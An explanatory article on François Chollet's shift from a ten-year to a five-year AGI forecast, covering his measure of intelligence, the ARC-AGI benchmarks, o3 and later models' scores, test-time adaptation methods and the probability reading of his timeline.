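# François Chollet's 2025 shortening of his AGI timeline and the reactions to it

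## What Chollet argued before 2025

François Chollet is a French software engineer and AI researcher who wrote Keras, a library for building neural networks, and in 2019 published ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles for testing machine intelligence. In 2024 he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the ARC Prize to reward progress on those puzzles. The two then founded Ndea, a company that pursues artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI Chollet means a system that can learn any skill a human can, about as efficiently as a human does. In August 2025 he said he expected AGI in about five years, down from his earlier estimate of ten. The change drew attention because he had long argued that the industry's main strategy, building ever larger language models, would not produce AGI. Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that learn to predict text, and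 chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them.

### Skill and intelligence

Chollet's argument starts from the distinction between skill and intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019). Skill is how well a system does a task, and intelligence is how efficiently it learns to do tasks it was not prepared for. Skill at chess is evidence of intelligence in a person, because nobody is born knowing the game and a strong player must have learned it with an ability that could have been used to learn something else. The same inference fails for a machine, because its developers can write the knowledge in by hand or supply unlimited practice games until it reaches any level of skill. The intelligence behind a chess program is therefore mostly that of the people who made it.

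A fair measure therefore has to allow for what the system started with and what it has seen since. Chollet's formula does this with algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. Take a task, and the shortest program that does it well enough. The system's priors are the share of that program which its starting state already supplies. Its experience is the relevant new information it takes in while practising, on the same scale. Generalisation difficulty is the share that someone would still have to write, even with the starting system in hand and the shortest program that handles the practice cases perfectly. It is high when the test differs a lot from the practice. Schematically, each task then contributes

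skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and intelligence is the average over many tasks, with more weight on the ones that matter more.

In a hypothetical example, two systems reach the same skill on a task of the same difficulty, and each starts with a fifth of the solution. To get there, the first needs information equal to another fifth of the solution, and the second needs three fifths. Adding these amounts gives denominators of 0.4 and 0.8, so the first system counts as twice as intelligent on this task. A system that could do the task from the start gets almost no credit, however well it performs, because the difficulty term is close to zero. A vast training run does not impress Chollet on its own because it raises the denominator as well as skill.

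Nobody can compute this formula as written, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet offered it as a guide for research and said it was not the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) supports the idea of skill-acquisition efficiency but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to it. That doubt is also relevant to the forecast, because AGI in Chollet's sense differs from AI that can do most jobs, and he has said that such AI might arrive without AGI.

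### One puzzle, worked

ARC-AGI-1, the original version, is Chollet's attempt to test the idea. It has 1,000 tasks: 400 for training and 600 for evaluation, of which Chollet kept 200 private. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, then a new input grid. The test-taker has to draw the whole missing output, including working out its size, and gets three tries and no partial credit. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as what makes something an object, how to count a few things, and simple geometry. They use no words or pictures of real things. *PotARCin* (2026) explains that, in terms of the definition, the example pairs are the experience and the rule behind them is the skill.

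The illustrative puzzle below has the same format and uses a theme from Chollet's paper, an object moving until it touches another. R is a red cell, B is a blue cell, and dots are empty cells.

```
Example 1
. . . . .        . . . . .
R . . . B   →    . . . R B
. . . . .        . . . . .
. . . . .        . . . . .
```

Example 2
. . B . .        . . B . .
. . . . .   →    . . R . .
. . . . .        . . . . .
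. . R . .        . . . . .

Test
. . . . .
. . . . .   →    ?
B . . R R
. . . . .
```

In both examples, blue stays put and red moves without changing colour or size. The first example fits several rules: move red three cells to the right, move red to the fourth column, or slide red right until it meets blue. None of these fits the second example, where red moves up two cells. Both examples fit the rule that red moves in a straight line towards blue and stops on contact. In the test grid, the two red cells touch, so they form one object. Blue is to their left, so the pair slides two cells left and stops. The third row of the answer is B R R . . and the other rows are empty.

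A solver with the stored rule "shift red three to the right" gets the first example right and the test wrong. One that already has "slide until contact" stored solves the puzzle without inferring anything new, so no single ARC puzzle can rule out memorisation. The collection as a whole is supposed to guard against it, because the puzzles vary and nobody outside has seen the private ones. The next puzzle may ask for the missing part of a symmetrical pattern, and the one after that for whichever shape appears most often. Chollet thought the natural approach was program synthesis, the automatic search for a short program that explains the examples. Such a solver would combine small operations (find the objects, move one, stop at contact) into candidate programs, keep those that reproduce the examples, and run the most promising of them on the test input.

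In 2019 Chollet suggested that a human-level ARC solver could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this "highly speculative" and compared it to the hope in 1973 that progress in computer chess would carry over to broader cognitive abilities. He also admitted that he had not established whether ARC scores predict anything outside ARC. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly objects that a definition tied this closely to one class of puzzle risks measuring aptitude for those puzzles. Any AGI forecast based on ARC scores has the same problem.

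### The case against language models

By 2024 Chollet was using these arguments against LLMs. On 11 June that year, the day the ARC Prize opened, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spent much of an hour-and-a-half interview, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, trying to persuade him that he was wrong.

Chollet described an LLM as a big "interpolative memory" that training fills with small reusable programs, each a pattern for solving some kind of problem. A prompt calls up one that fits, and the model applies it to the new values. Patel brought up a school maths question about the ages of pupils in a class, from a test on which models were scoring 95%. Chollet was willing to call that reasoning in one sense, because the model recognises the type of problem and fills in the numbers. But he cared about reasoning in the sense of building a new program out of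 old parts when no stored one fits, and he thought LLMs were very poor at that. As evidence, he said a model could handle a cipher that shifts letters by three or five places, both common on the internet, but would fail with a shift of nine.

His better evidence was ARC. He later wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 close to 0% and GPT-4o 5%. Scaling from 2020 to 2024 had therefore added five percentage points on a test where brute-force search had scored up to 50% years earlier. Chollet told Patel that ordinary people scored about 85%. Patel wondered whether the people tested, who were workers from an online task marketplace, were really ordinary.

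Scores on other benchmarks had kept rising. In Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet*, Chollet explained that a model can pass these tests from memory, so a bigger memory does better. The article also reports that scores can drop sharply when researchers reword the questions. Patel countered that the company Scale AI had written new questions in the style of that school maths test, and while some models did much worse on them, the leading ones did as well as before. This is evidence against the theory that models memorise answers, but weaker evidence against Chollet's theory, since a model can also apply a stored template to new numbers.

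Patel mainly argued that larger-scale pretraining itself produces the ability to learn. Google had given its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book and a dictionary for a language that has fewer than 200 living speakers and was not in the training data, and the model could then translate it. Patel said he could not do that with a Spanish dictionary. Chollet replied that if this were real learning, LLMs would do very well on ARC, whose puzzles are far simpler. He assumed that Gemini had found a suitable template in its enormous training data.

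*On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, a commentary from June 2024, agrees with Chollet on most points but not clearly on this one. It does seem odd that a model could handle the language but not the puzzles. The template explanation is hard to test because almost any success can look like retrieval if the memory is large enough, and Patel complained that Chollet was calling "memorization" what anyone would call "learning" in a child. The appeal to ARC is easier to check, but it works only as long as LLMs keep failing at ARC.

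The two sides were closer than they sounded. Patel said that even his most optimistic friends did not think scale was enough. They expected to add some kind of deliberate reasoning on top of a large model and thought this would be fairly easy. Chollet thought it was the hard part. He wanted a hybrid system that would search through possible programs, with a neural network guiding the search. He could already point to a partial success by Jack Cole, an ARC competitor, who had reached about 35% with a small language model by training it on millions of generated puzzles and then briefly retraining it on each test puzzle. Chollet said such a model scored 1 or 2% without the retraining. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timelines, because it concerned how long the reasoning component would take to build, although nobody named a year.

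Chollet also said he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted on the spot to a task that was new to it. He was "pretty skeptical" that an LLM would score 80% on ARC within a year, and if one did he would ask how, because a developer could brute-force the test by training a model on enough similar puzzles. When Patel asked whether 80% would put the field on track for AGI, he answered "Quite possibly, yes", as long as the training had not tried to anticipate the test. He still argued against LLMs that August at the AGI-24 conference in Seattle, where, according to *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he attributed their apparent progress in weak areas to superficial, brittle fixes. In December OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on ARC.

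### Where the ten years come from

In the interview, Chollet also said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He argued that it had caused the leading labs to stop publishing their research, and that excitement over its models had drawn nearly everyone into LLMs, which he called an off-ramp on the way to AGI. He said progress was faster around 2015, when perhaps a thousandth as many people worked on AI, because they were trying more things. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated the remark about OpenAI in TechRadar in October 2026.

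The first reason has some support, since Knoop pointed out in the same conversation that OpenAI's GPT-4 paper had left out the technical detail. But Chollet did not say how he got the number, and it is hard to see how anyone could work it out, because it compares the real field with an imaginary one that explored more widely. It also leaves out the money and computing power that the LLM boom brought in, some of which could serve other approaches.

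The remark describes a delay but gives no date for AGI, and Chollet gives none elsewhere in the Patel interview. The closest he came was a forecast that there would be more software engineers in five years, not fewer. In his December 2024 post for ARC Prize, he gave a criterion but no year, writing that AGI will be here once it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people and hard for AI.

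Chollet had mentioned a number of years once before, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet* (September 2019), as an example of overselling. A company might tell investors that the field was moving so fast that AGI would arrive within 15 years, and he worried about the backlash when such promises failed. The ten-year figure therefore seems to rest on his own recollection in August 2025, not on a forecast he published at the time. If he did hold that view in 2024, he expected AGI in about 2034, the same year the 2019 sales pitch implied. That isn't quite a contradiction, since in 2019 he objected to people raising money on the promise.

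## The o3 result and test-time adaptation

Chollet had told Patel that if a language model reached 80% on ARC, he would ask how it had done so. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. ARC Prize had tested a preview version on 100 unpublished ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Within the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit, o3 scored 75.7%. With 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%.

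| | Cheaper run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Text generated per puzzle | 335,000 tokens | 57 million tokens |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

A token is a word or part of a word. The costs are estimates, because o3 was not yet on sale, and they have changed a lot. The first estimate for the cheaper run was $20 a puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) put the two runs at $200 and $20,000 a puzzle. The table gives ARC Prize's revision of December 2025, which uses the price of a later OpenAI model, o3-pro. At that price, the cheaper run would have cost about $11,600 for the 500 puzzles that the limit covers, slightly over the limit. A person cost ARC Prize about $5 a puzzle.

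In the announcement, Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, but that he did not think it was AGI. Even the larger run failed about 9% of the public evaluation puzzles, which people find straightforward. Early trials suggested that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder version then in preparation. He expected a smart person to score over 95% on it.

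It isn't clear that o3 met Chollet's condition that the training must not try to anticipate the test. OpenAI had trained the model on 300 of the 400 public training puzzles. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, objected that people need no such preparation, so o3's score can't be compared with theirs. In o3's defence, ARC Prize publishes those puzzles for training, and each hidden puzzle has its own rule. OpenAI staff also said the puzzles were a tiny fraction of the training data. But ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 trained without them, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much they helped.

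### Adapting during the test

Chollet's answer to his own question was test-time adaptation, a family of methods by which a system changes its behaviour, or searches for a solution, while it works on a new task. A typical LLM of 2023 stayed fixed after training and began its answer without searching first. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes how entrants to the 2024 competition had already used test-time adaptation on far smaller budgets than o3's.

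**Test-time training** adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to suit each puzzle. The solver starts with a language model, usually a small one, that has been trained on many ARC-like puzzles (one collection has 400,000). It expands the test puzzle's few example pairs into a larger set, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping the colours, and briefly trains a copy of the model on that set. The adapted copy then draws the missing grid directly. In the puzzle where red slides until it meets blue, the rotated grids would show red moving in all four directions, so "towards blue" would fit the data and "to the right" would not. The solver makes a fresh copy of the original model for the next puzzle.

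This method raised the score of MindsAI, Jack Cole's team, from 33% to 55.5% on the private puzzles. MindsAI did not publish its code, so the prize went to another team, the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%. No system that drew the answer directly with frozen weights had scored above 11%. The method's main weakness is that it produces a grid without a rule that anyone can check against the examples, so a nearly right answer looks the same as a right one. The ARChitects partly addressed this by favouring answers that stayed the same when they transformed the puzzle. The method also relies heavily on practice with ARC-like puzzles, so the objection to o3's training applies more strongly to these entries.

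**Program search** is the program synthesis that Chollet had in mind in 2019. A system builds candidate programs and keeps those that reproduce the examples. The candidates can come from a library of small grid operations or from a language model that writes code, and some systems also repair programs that almost work. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs per puzzle and debug the most promising ones. His system scored 43% on the unpublished puzzles later used to test o3, while GPT-4o alone scored 5%.

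Search gets harder as programs get longer. With 100 operations to choose from, there are a million three-step programs and a trillion six-step ones. A language model narrows the choice, but in 2024 this had not clearly beaten blind enumeration. Chollet and colleagues estimated that Greenblatt's method would need about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85%. A program can also fit every example and still be wrong. If the sliding puzzle had come with only its first example, "move red three cells to the right" would have fit that example but been the wrong rule.

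Program search and direct drawing solved different puzzles. The best entries using only one of these methods scored around 40%, and the top entries combined both. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), by Ekin Akyürek and colleagues, whose system scored 47.5%, also found that adding program synthesis to test-time training improved results.

**Long chains of reasoning** let a model work through a puzzle in text, without changing its weights or running a program. The model receives the puzzle as text, with digits for colours. It writes out a possible rule, compares it with the examples, backtracks if the rule doesn't fit, and eventually gives a grid. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train o1 and o3 to do this at length. An early version of o1 scored 18% on the 2024 leaderboard. The model can check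 a rule only through its own reading of the grids, and writing more does not guarantee a better answer. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) found that o3's longer answers were more often wrong, presumably in part because harder puzzles take longer. On puzzles that o3 solved at both medium and high settings, the high setting used more tokens to reach the same answer.

### What o3 was doing

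OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked, and Chollet said his account was speculation. He still held that an ordinary LLM cannot combine its stored programs into a new one, but he proposed that o3 does this in natural language, with a chain of reasoning as the program and the LLM as the computer that runs it. For the sliding puzzle, the program might be "find the red object, find blue, move red towards it, stop on contact". o3 would explore many such chains, presumably with a second model to evaluate them, somewhat as DeepMind's AlphaZero looks ahead through possible moves in a board game.

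This is close to the guided search he had recommended to Patel, but he noted two differences. A computer cannot run a paragraph of English on the grids to check whether the output matches, so a model has to evaluate the paragraph, and its evaluation may be wrong on unfamiliar tasks. He also thought o3 relied on examples of reasoning from human experts, whereas AlphaZero can learn a game by itself.

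Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought the comparison with AlphaZero was misguided. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), he argued that o3 was a single language model, built like o1 with more reinforcement learning, and that the extra computation was used to attempt each puzzle repeatedly and select the most common answer. OpenAI employees also described o3 as just a model trained with reinforcement learning. The token counts support Lambert. Both runs averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the 172-fold increase seems to have gone into more attempts rather than deeper search within each one.

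Chollet's looser claim, that a chain of reasoning works like a program, is compatible with this. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) repeats the claim and cites passages in which models identify a failed rule and start again. The claim is more a description of the text than a testable theory of how the models work. But if Lambert is right, the missing ability came from further training of an LLM, with no separate search component, roughly as Patel's optimistic friends had expected.

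The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected to the number of attempts. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), she recalled writing that "brute-force compute" defeated the purpose of the test. She withdrew the term because an LLM generates its attempts far more cleverly than blind enumeration does, but she still thought that a solver should need little computation. The lower-compute run partly addresses her objection, because six attempts were enough for 75.7% and the next thousand or so added only 12 points.

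Mitchell wanted to know whether o3 had learned abstractions that carry over to other settings, which ARC scores cannot show. She cited an earlier system that played the video game Breakout very well until researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels. She proposed testing o3 on variants of the ARC puzzles and on the same concepts in other domains.

Chollet's own announcement contains another reason for caution about o3's score. A large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could by then score 81% on the private puzzles, even though these entries were specialized for ARC and not generally intelligent. The o3 score impressed people partly because o3 was a general-purpose model. It had also raised the record on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 25%.

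### The break with pretraining scaling

On 16 June 2025, Chollet discussed the limits of scaling in a talk at AI Startup School in San Francisco, which the Y Combinator Startup Podcast released in July. Developers had by then scaled up base models, meaning LLMs without test-time adaptation, roughly 50,000-fold. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he said this had raised their scores on ARC-AGI-1 to only about 10%, with GPT-4.5 as the latest example, while people scored above 95%.

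A factor of 50,000 is a little under five tenfold increases, so each one had added about two percentage points. At that rate, reaching 85% would take about 35 more. This shows why Chollet thought the method had reached its limit, though it isn't a forecast, since benchmark scores often rise slowly and then quickly. Then the scores of systems that adapt during the test rose from 18% to 75.7% within months. Chollet had said in December, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." Greenblatt's entry is probably the clearest evidence for this, because he kept GPT-4o as it was, changed only what happened during the test, and got more than eight times the score.

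The figures show that bigger base models were not enough for ARC, but size may still have mattered to o3. Lambert suspected that o3 had a larger base model than o1, and he quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that models were originally scaled up because they "weren't smart enough" for reinforcement learning from human feedback. On that view, the later training depended on what models gained from pretraining. o3 also depended on scaling up reinforcement learning and the computation used during the test.

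Some evidence from the 2025 competition favours Chollet. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million weights, far fewer than an LLM, and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 by repeatedly revising its own answer. Another entry, CompressARC, starts from random weights, trains only on the puzzle it is solving, and solved 20%. Both are specialist puzzle solvers, so they don't show what a general system needs, but they make it hard to argue that ARC requires a huge store of knowledge. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

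### The released o3 and ARC-AGI-2

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it again. On ARC-AGI-1, it scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a valid score.

The lower score doesn't confirm that the December result came from ARC training, as some people had argued. OpenAI said it had not trained the new version directly on the puzzles, but that version was also a different model, with less computation available and extra tuning for chat, and nobody has separated these effects. The result does give a more modest estimate of what o3 could do without special treatment. A score of 53% is far below 87.5% but still about five times what Chollet reported for GPT-4.5.

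ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, was a much harder test than ARC-AGI-1. It keeps the coloured grids and example pairs but is designed mainly to defeat blind search. Chollet and colleagues found that the entries in the 2020 competition had between them solved 49% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, mostly by brute force, although the best single entry scored 20%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) points out that most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles take only one or two steps of reasoning. The new puzzles combine several rules, make each step depend on the result of the last, or define their own symbols. In one puzzle, coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key, and a shape takes the colour of the rectangle that has the same number of holes.

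Chollet and colleagues tested candidate puzzles on 407 people, and each puzzle that went into the evaluation sets was solved by at least two of them. This is a lower bar than "100% solvable" may suggest, because participants correctly solved only 66% of the grids they attempted.

In spring 2025 every AI system scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-2. The released o3 scored 1.9% at low reasoning effort and 2.9% at medium, and the ARChitects' system, which had scored 56% on the comparable ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, got 2.5%. In his June talk Chollet contrasted o3's 1–2% with the 0% of base models such as GPT-4.5 and Llama 4. His own paper treats anything under 5% as noise, so that difference is weak evidence for test-time adaptation. His case depended on ARC-AGI-1, which he was replacing because brute force could solve too much of it.

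Newer systems have since beaten those scores. By the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.81 a puzzle. It reached 54% at $31 a puzzle with a harness from the company Poetiq, software that has the model check and revise its answers. The winning competition entry scored 24% at $0.20 a puzzle, and newer models scored higher in 2026.

The rise brought back the question of training data. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, Chollet and colleagues noticed that the model matched digits to colours in its reasoning as ARC does (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training and that this probably helped its score, though they could not measure how much. A developer could go further by having a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, until a new one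 required hardly any adaptation. The colour codes are weak evidence of that, because ARC's public puzzles have been on the internet since 2019 and a model could have learned the codes there.

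## From ten years to five: the forecast and its later revisions

Chollet gave his new forecast in another conversation with Patel. Both figures, ten years and five, were rough, and he gave no range or probabilities. He cut five years from his timeline, but the expected date moved by only about four, from 2034 to 2030, because a year had passed between the two forecasts.

### What the forecast assumes

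The reasoning starts from the claim that AI systems can now adapt to problems that are new to them. o3 supports this directly, as Chollet acknowledged when OpenAI announced the model. But he also considered ARC-AGI-1 about the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to work out a new kind of problem on the spot. Passing it showed that a system had some fluid intelligence but revealed little about how much. Even so, going from none to some could reasonably shorten a forecast by years, because the forecast no longer has to allow time for a discovery that might not have come.

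He also thought that researchers were now working on the right ideas. o3's success gives this some support, since it drew the leading labs towards test-time adaptation, which he had been recommending. But success on puzzles can't show that these ideas are sufficient for AGI.

From there, he expected some team to reach the core of the solution within a couple of years, or by about August 2027. This is a judgement about the pace of research, which no benchmark score could establish. Chollet knows the work unusually well because his company, Ndea, is one of the teams attempting it, but that also gives him a reason to be optimistic. If a team did reach the core in 2027, a 2030 date would leave about three years to turn it into a general system, and he did not explain why that would be enough.

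Finally, he expected the missing part to come from combining program synthesis with deep learning. The best entries in the 2024 competition did this, which is a little evidence for his view. But the competition tested only coloured-grid puzzles, and the forecast is about any skill a human can learn.

The forecast depends on all of these claims being true, at least if AGI is to arrive by the route he describes. If he were certain that models can adapt, and gave each of the other three claims an 80% chance assuming the ones before it were true, the chance of all three would be about 51%. So a person could be quite confident in each claim and still give the 2030 forecast only about even odds.

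### A library of reusable programs

Chollet described his preferred route to AGI in the June 2025 talk that also covered the limits of scaling. He distinguished two kinds of abstraction. Deep learning is good at the first, which works with continuous similarity, as when a person recognises a face or senses that a chess move is promising. The second works with exact structure, as when a programmer notices that two pieces of code do the same thing and replaces both with one function. He thought current models were poor at the second kind and that a general system would need both.

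He proposed to combine them in a guided program search, like the one he had described to Patel, that draws on a library of reusable parts. According to The Decoder, the system would discover new abstractions as it solved problems and add them to the library, making later programs easier to assemble.

A library helps because it makes programs shorter. Suppose a system with 100 basic operations has saved two three-step routines from earlier puzzles, including "slide until contact". If a new puzzle needs those two routines in sequence, the solution takes two steps instead of six. With 102 entries in the library, the system has 10,404 two-step programs to try instead of a trillion six-step ones.

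The library shortens the search less as it grows. With 10,000 entries, there are 100 million two-step programs, and most of the saved routines will be irrelevant to any given task. If the neural network can narrow each step to ten plausible choices, only 100 of those programs need to be searched. But if it guesses poorly on unfamiliar tasks, the search will be slow on the tasks that most depend on it. It is also unclear how well routines learned in one field would carry over to another, such as whether "slide until contact", which is useful in many grid puzzles, would help in contract law.

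The library would also give the system a memory, which the test-time training entries of 2024 lacked because they started over with each puzzle. Patel likewise thinks today's models lack continual learning, the ability to keep and build on what they learn in use.

Summify's *ARC-AGI-3, Beyond Deep Learning & A New Approach To ML*, a summary of a 2026 interview, describes Ndea's program synthesis research as an attempt to found a new branch of machine learning, whose models would be closer to optimal than those of deep learning. This is more ambitious than adding search to a language model, and it makes the 2030 date harder to justify from o3, which was a language model.

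### A shorter timeline without scaling

Chollet kept arguing against scaling after he shortened his timeline. The abstract of his talk at a NeurIPS workshop later that year opens with "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization" (Chollet, 2025, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*).

Chollet could shorten his timeline and still argue against pretraining scaling, because the timeline covers every route to AGI and the argument concerns only one. Someone who thinks an approach is a dead end will expect AGI sooner when other researchers abandon it. If Chollet believed his own complaint that the rush into LLMs had set AGI back by five to ten years, he should have shortened his forecast when the labs began to invest heavily in test-time adaptation, and a cut of about four years is at least the right order of magnitude.

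This defence works only if o3 was a departure from scaling. People who see o3 as a large language model with more training of another kind can reply that the labs never changed course, and that Chollet moved his date because the approach he had called a dead end kept making progress. His position is easiest to defend if he claims only that scaling up pretraining, with larger models, more data and more computation, is not enough.

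Expecting AGI in 2030 also doesn't commit Chollet to expecting a singularity, in which AI improves itself faster and faster until humans can no longer control or understand it. In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, he argued against that idea on the grounds that a mind's achievements depend on its body, surroundings, tools and culture as well as its brain, so a better brain alone soon runs into other limits. He also pointed out that self-improving systems already exist, such as science, which produces tools and knowledge that help scientists do more science. Yet he thought scientific progress had been roughly linear while the number of researchers grew exponentially. He attributed this to each discovery being harder than the last and larger groups being harder to coordinate.

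The comparison with science is a good reason to expect bottlenecks, but a weaker guide to how severe they will be. A human researcher takes decades to raise and train, while an AI researcher could be copied in minutes, and copies might coordinate more easily than people do. Experiments would still take time. The August forecast doesn't depend on how severe the bottlenecks are, because its reasoning doesn't require AI to speed up AI research.

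### What "five years" means as a probability

Chollet gave no probability distribution, so any probabilities are illustrative. The simplest assumption is that AGI, if it hasn't already arrived, has the same chance of arriving each year. If "ten years" is the median, meaning AGI is as likely as not to arrive by then, the yearly chance is 6.7%. A median of five years raises it to 12.9%.

| | Median of ten years | Median of five years |
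|---|---|---|
| Chance within three years | 1 − 2^(−3/10) ≈ 19% | 1 − 2^(−3/5) ≈ 34% |
| Chance within ten years | 50% | 75% |

On this assumption, the shorter timeline raises the probability of AGI within the next three years by about 15 percentage points. That matters to anyone who has to prepare for AGI, but it is less dramatic than "halved his timeline" sounds. Even the shorter forecast leaves a one-in-four chance of no AGI by August 2035.

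However, a constant yearly chance probably doesn't fit Chollet's forecast. He expected a team to find the core of the solution first and then build it out, which makes AGI unlikely in the first two years and more likely around 2030. He would therefore probably have put the chance of AGI within three years below 34%.

### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026, the month he discussed his work in Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026), Chollet predicted that AGI would arrive in 2030 or the early 2030s. This was the same as his August forecast or slightly later, even though the best score on ARC-AGI-2 had risen from about 3% to over 50% in 2025. He seems to have discounted that rise because he thought the big labs had targeted the benchmark directly.

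ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 the same month. Unlike the earlier versions, it consists of small turn-based games without instructions or worked examples, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this tests exploration, building a model of the game, setting goals, and planning. People can solve all the games.

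A simple game of this type might show a red square, a blue square and a wall, with four buttons. The player presses one, and the red square slides right until it hits the wall. After a few more presses, red touches blue and a new level begins, so touching blue is presumably the goal. The new level has a closed gate and a yellow square. The player has to guess that the yellow square does something, test the guess, and plan a route that opens the gate first.

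The score depends on how many actions the player takes. At the launch, ARC Prize divided a human baseline by the number of actions the AI took to finish the level, then squared the result, with a maximum of 100%. If the baseline was 10 actions, an AI that took 20 got 25% for the level, and one that took 100 got 1%. The leading models, which scored under 1%, could therefore have finished more than 1% of the levels but wasted many moves.

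Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 7.8% in early July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got 30.2% two weeks later. In early September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced a score of 99.9%.

### How much of the score was the harness

ARC Prize had tested Astra with two harnesses, programs that control what a model sees and what it can carry from one step to the next. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself between moves. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses the conversation when it gets long.

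Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW pointed this out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admitted that its own coverage had made the same mistake. Hacker News commenter intenex noticed that the scorecard also contained an estimate of about 30% for Sol with the better harness, which allows a comparison in both conditions.

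| | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Switching from Sol to Astra added about 55 points in the standard harness and about 70 with the adapter. The adapter added about 22 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. So the harness mattered a lot, but most of the rise came from the new model. Astra's visible reasoning effort mattered surprisingly little once it could retain its earlier reasoning. TNW reports that it scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning setting was "none".

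The lower number isn't obviously fairer. A standard harness makes companies easier to compare, but people remember their own thoughts while they play, and the adapter uses features available to any developer. The performance of the whole system also seems more relevant to a forecast of when AI systems will reach human ability. The case for the standard harness would be stronger if the adapter contained knowledge of the games, but preserving reasoning and compressing text are general-purpose functions.

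Astra was also efficient, using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize. The standard run cost about $26,000 at the highest reasoning setting, less than the $48,000 at medium, because more reasoning per move meant fewer moves. This is close to the kind of efficiency Chollet had asked for since 2019, but his formula also counts a system's priors and relevant training experience against it, while the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions in the game. Astra needed little practice with each game, but the score doesn't reflect the vast amount of training it had beforehand.

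The way Astra played also bears on Chollet's roadmap. It wrote the rules of each game as compact logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomed this as a vindication of symbolic methods, though not as proof of AGI. The approach resembles program synthesis, since the model infers a small set of rules and uses it to work out what to do. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how the system produces these rules, and Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI credited "years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning, and post-training". Astra is therefore better evidence for an early AGI date than for Chollet's route to AGI. If a language model can learn to write and use such programs through more training, a separate search engine and library may be unnecessary.

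### After Astra

Around the launch of ARC-AGI-3, Chollet had already said that any rapid improvement on the benchmark would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. In February, however, he had warned that scores would "go up fast" if the big labs targeted it. A rapid rise caused by training on many similar games would be weaker evidence of general ability, and it is unclear how much of this training OpenAI did.

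Chollet himself took Astra seriously. In a post copied into the same Hacker News thread, he recalled predicting that a leading model would saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, depending on how much labs targeted it. It took six months, "about 2x faster than I anticipated", and he thought the speed of progress would surprise many people. Knoop wrote that there was not enough evidence to call Astra AGI.

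Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese report based on an article in The Decoder, said that Chollet had also brought his AGI forecast forward, but it gave no new date. The "twice as fast" in the post refers to the benchmark, so it does not justify halving the time left until 2030 to get a forecast of 2028. His most recent forecast with specific years is still the one from March.

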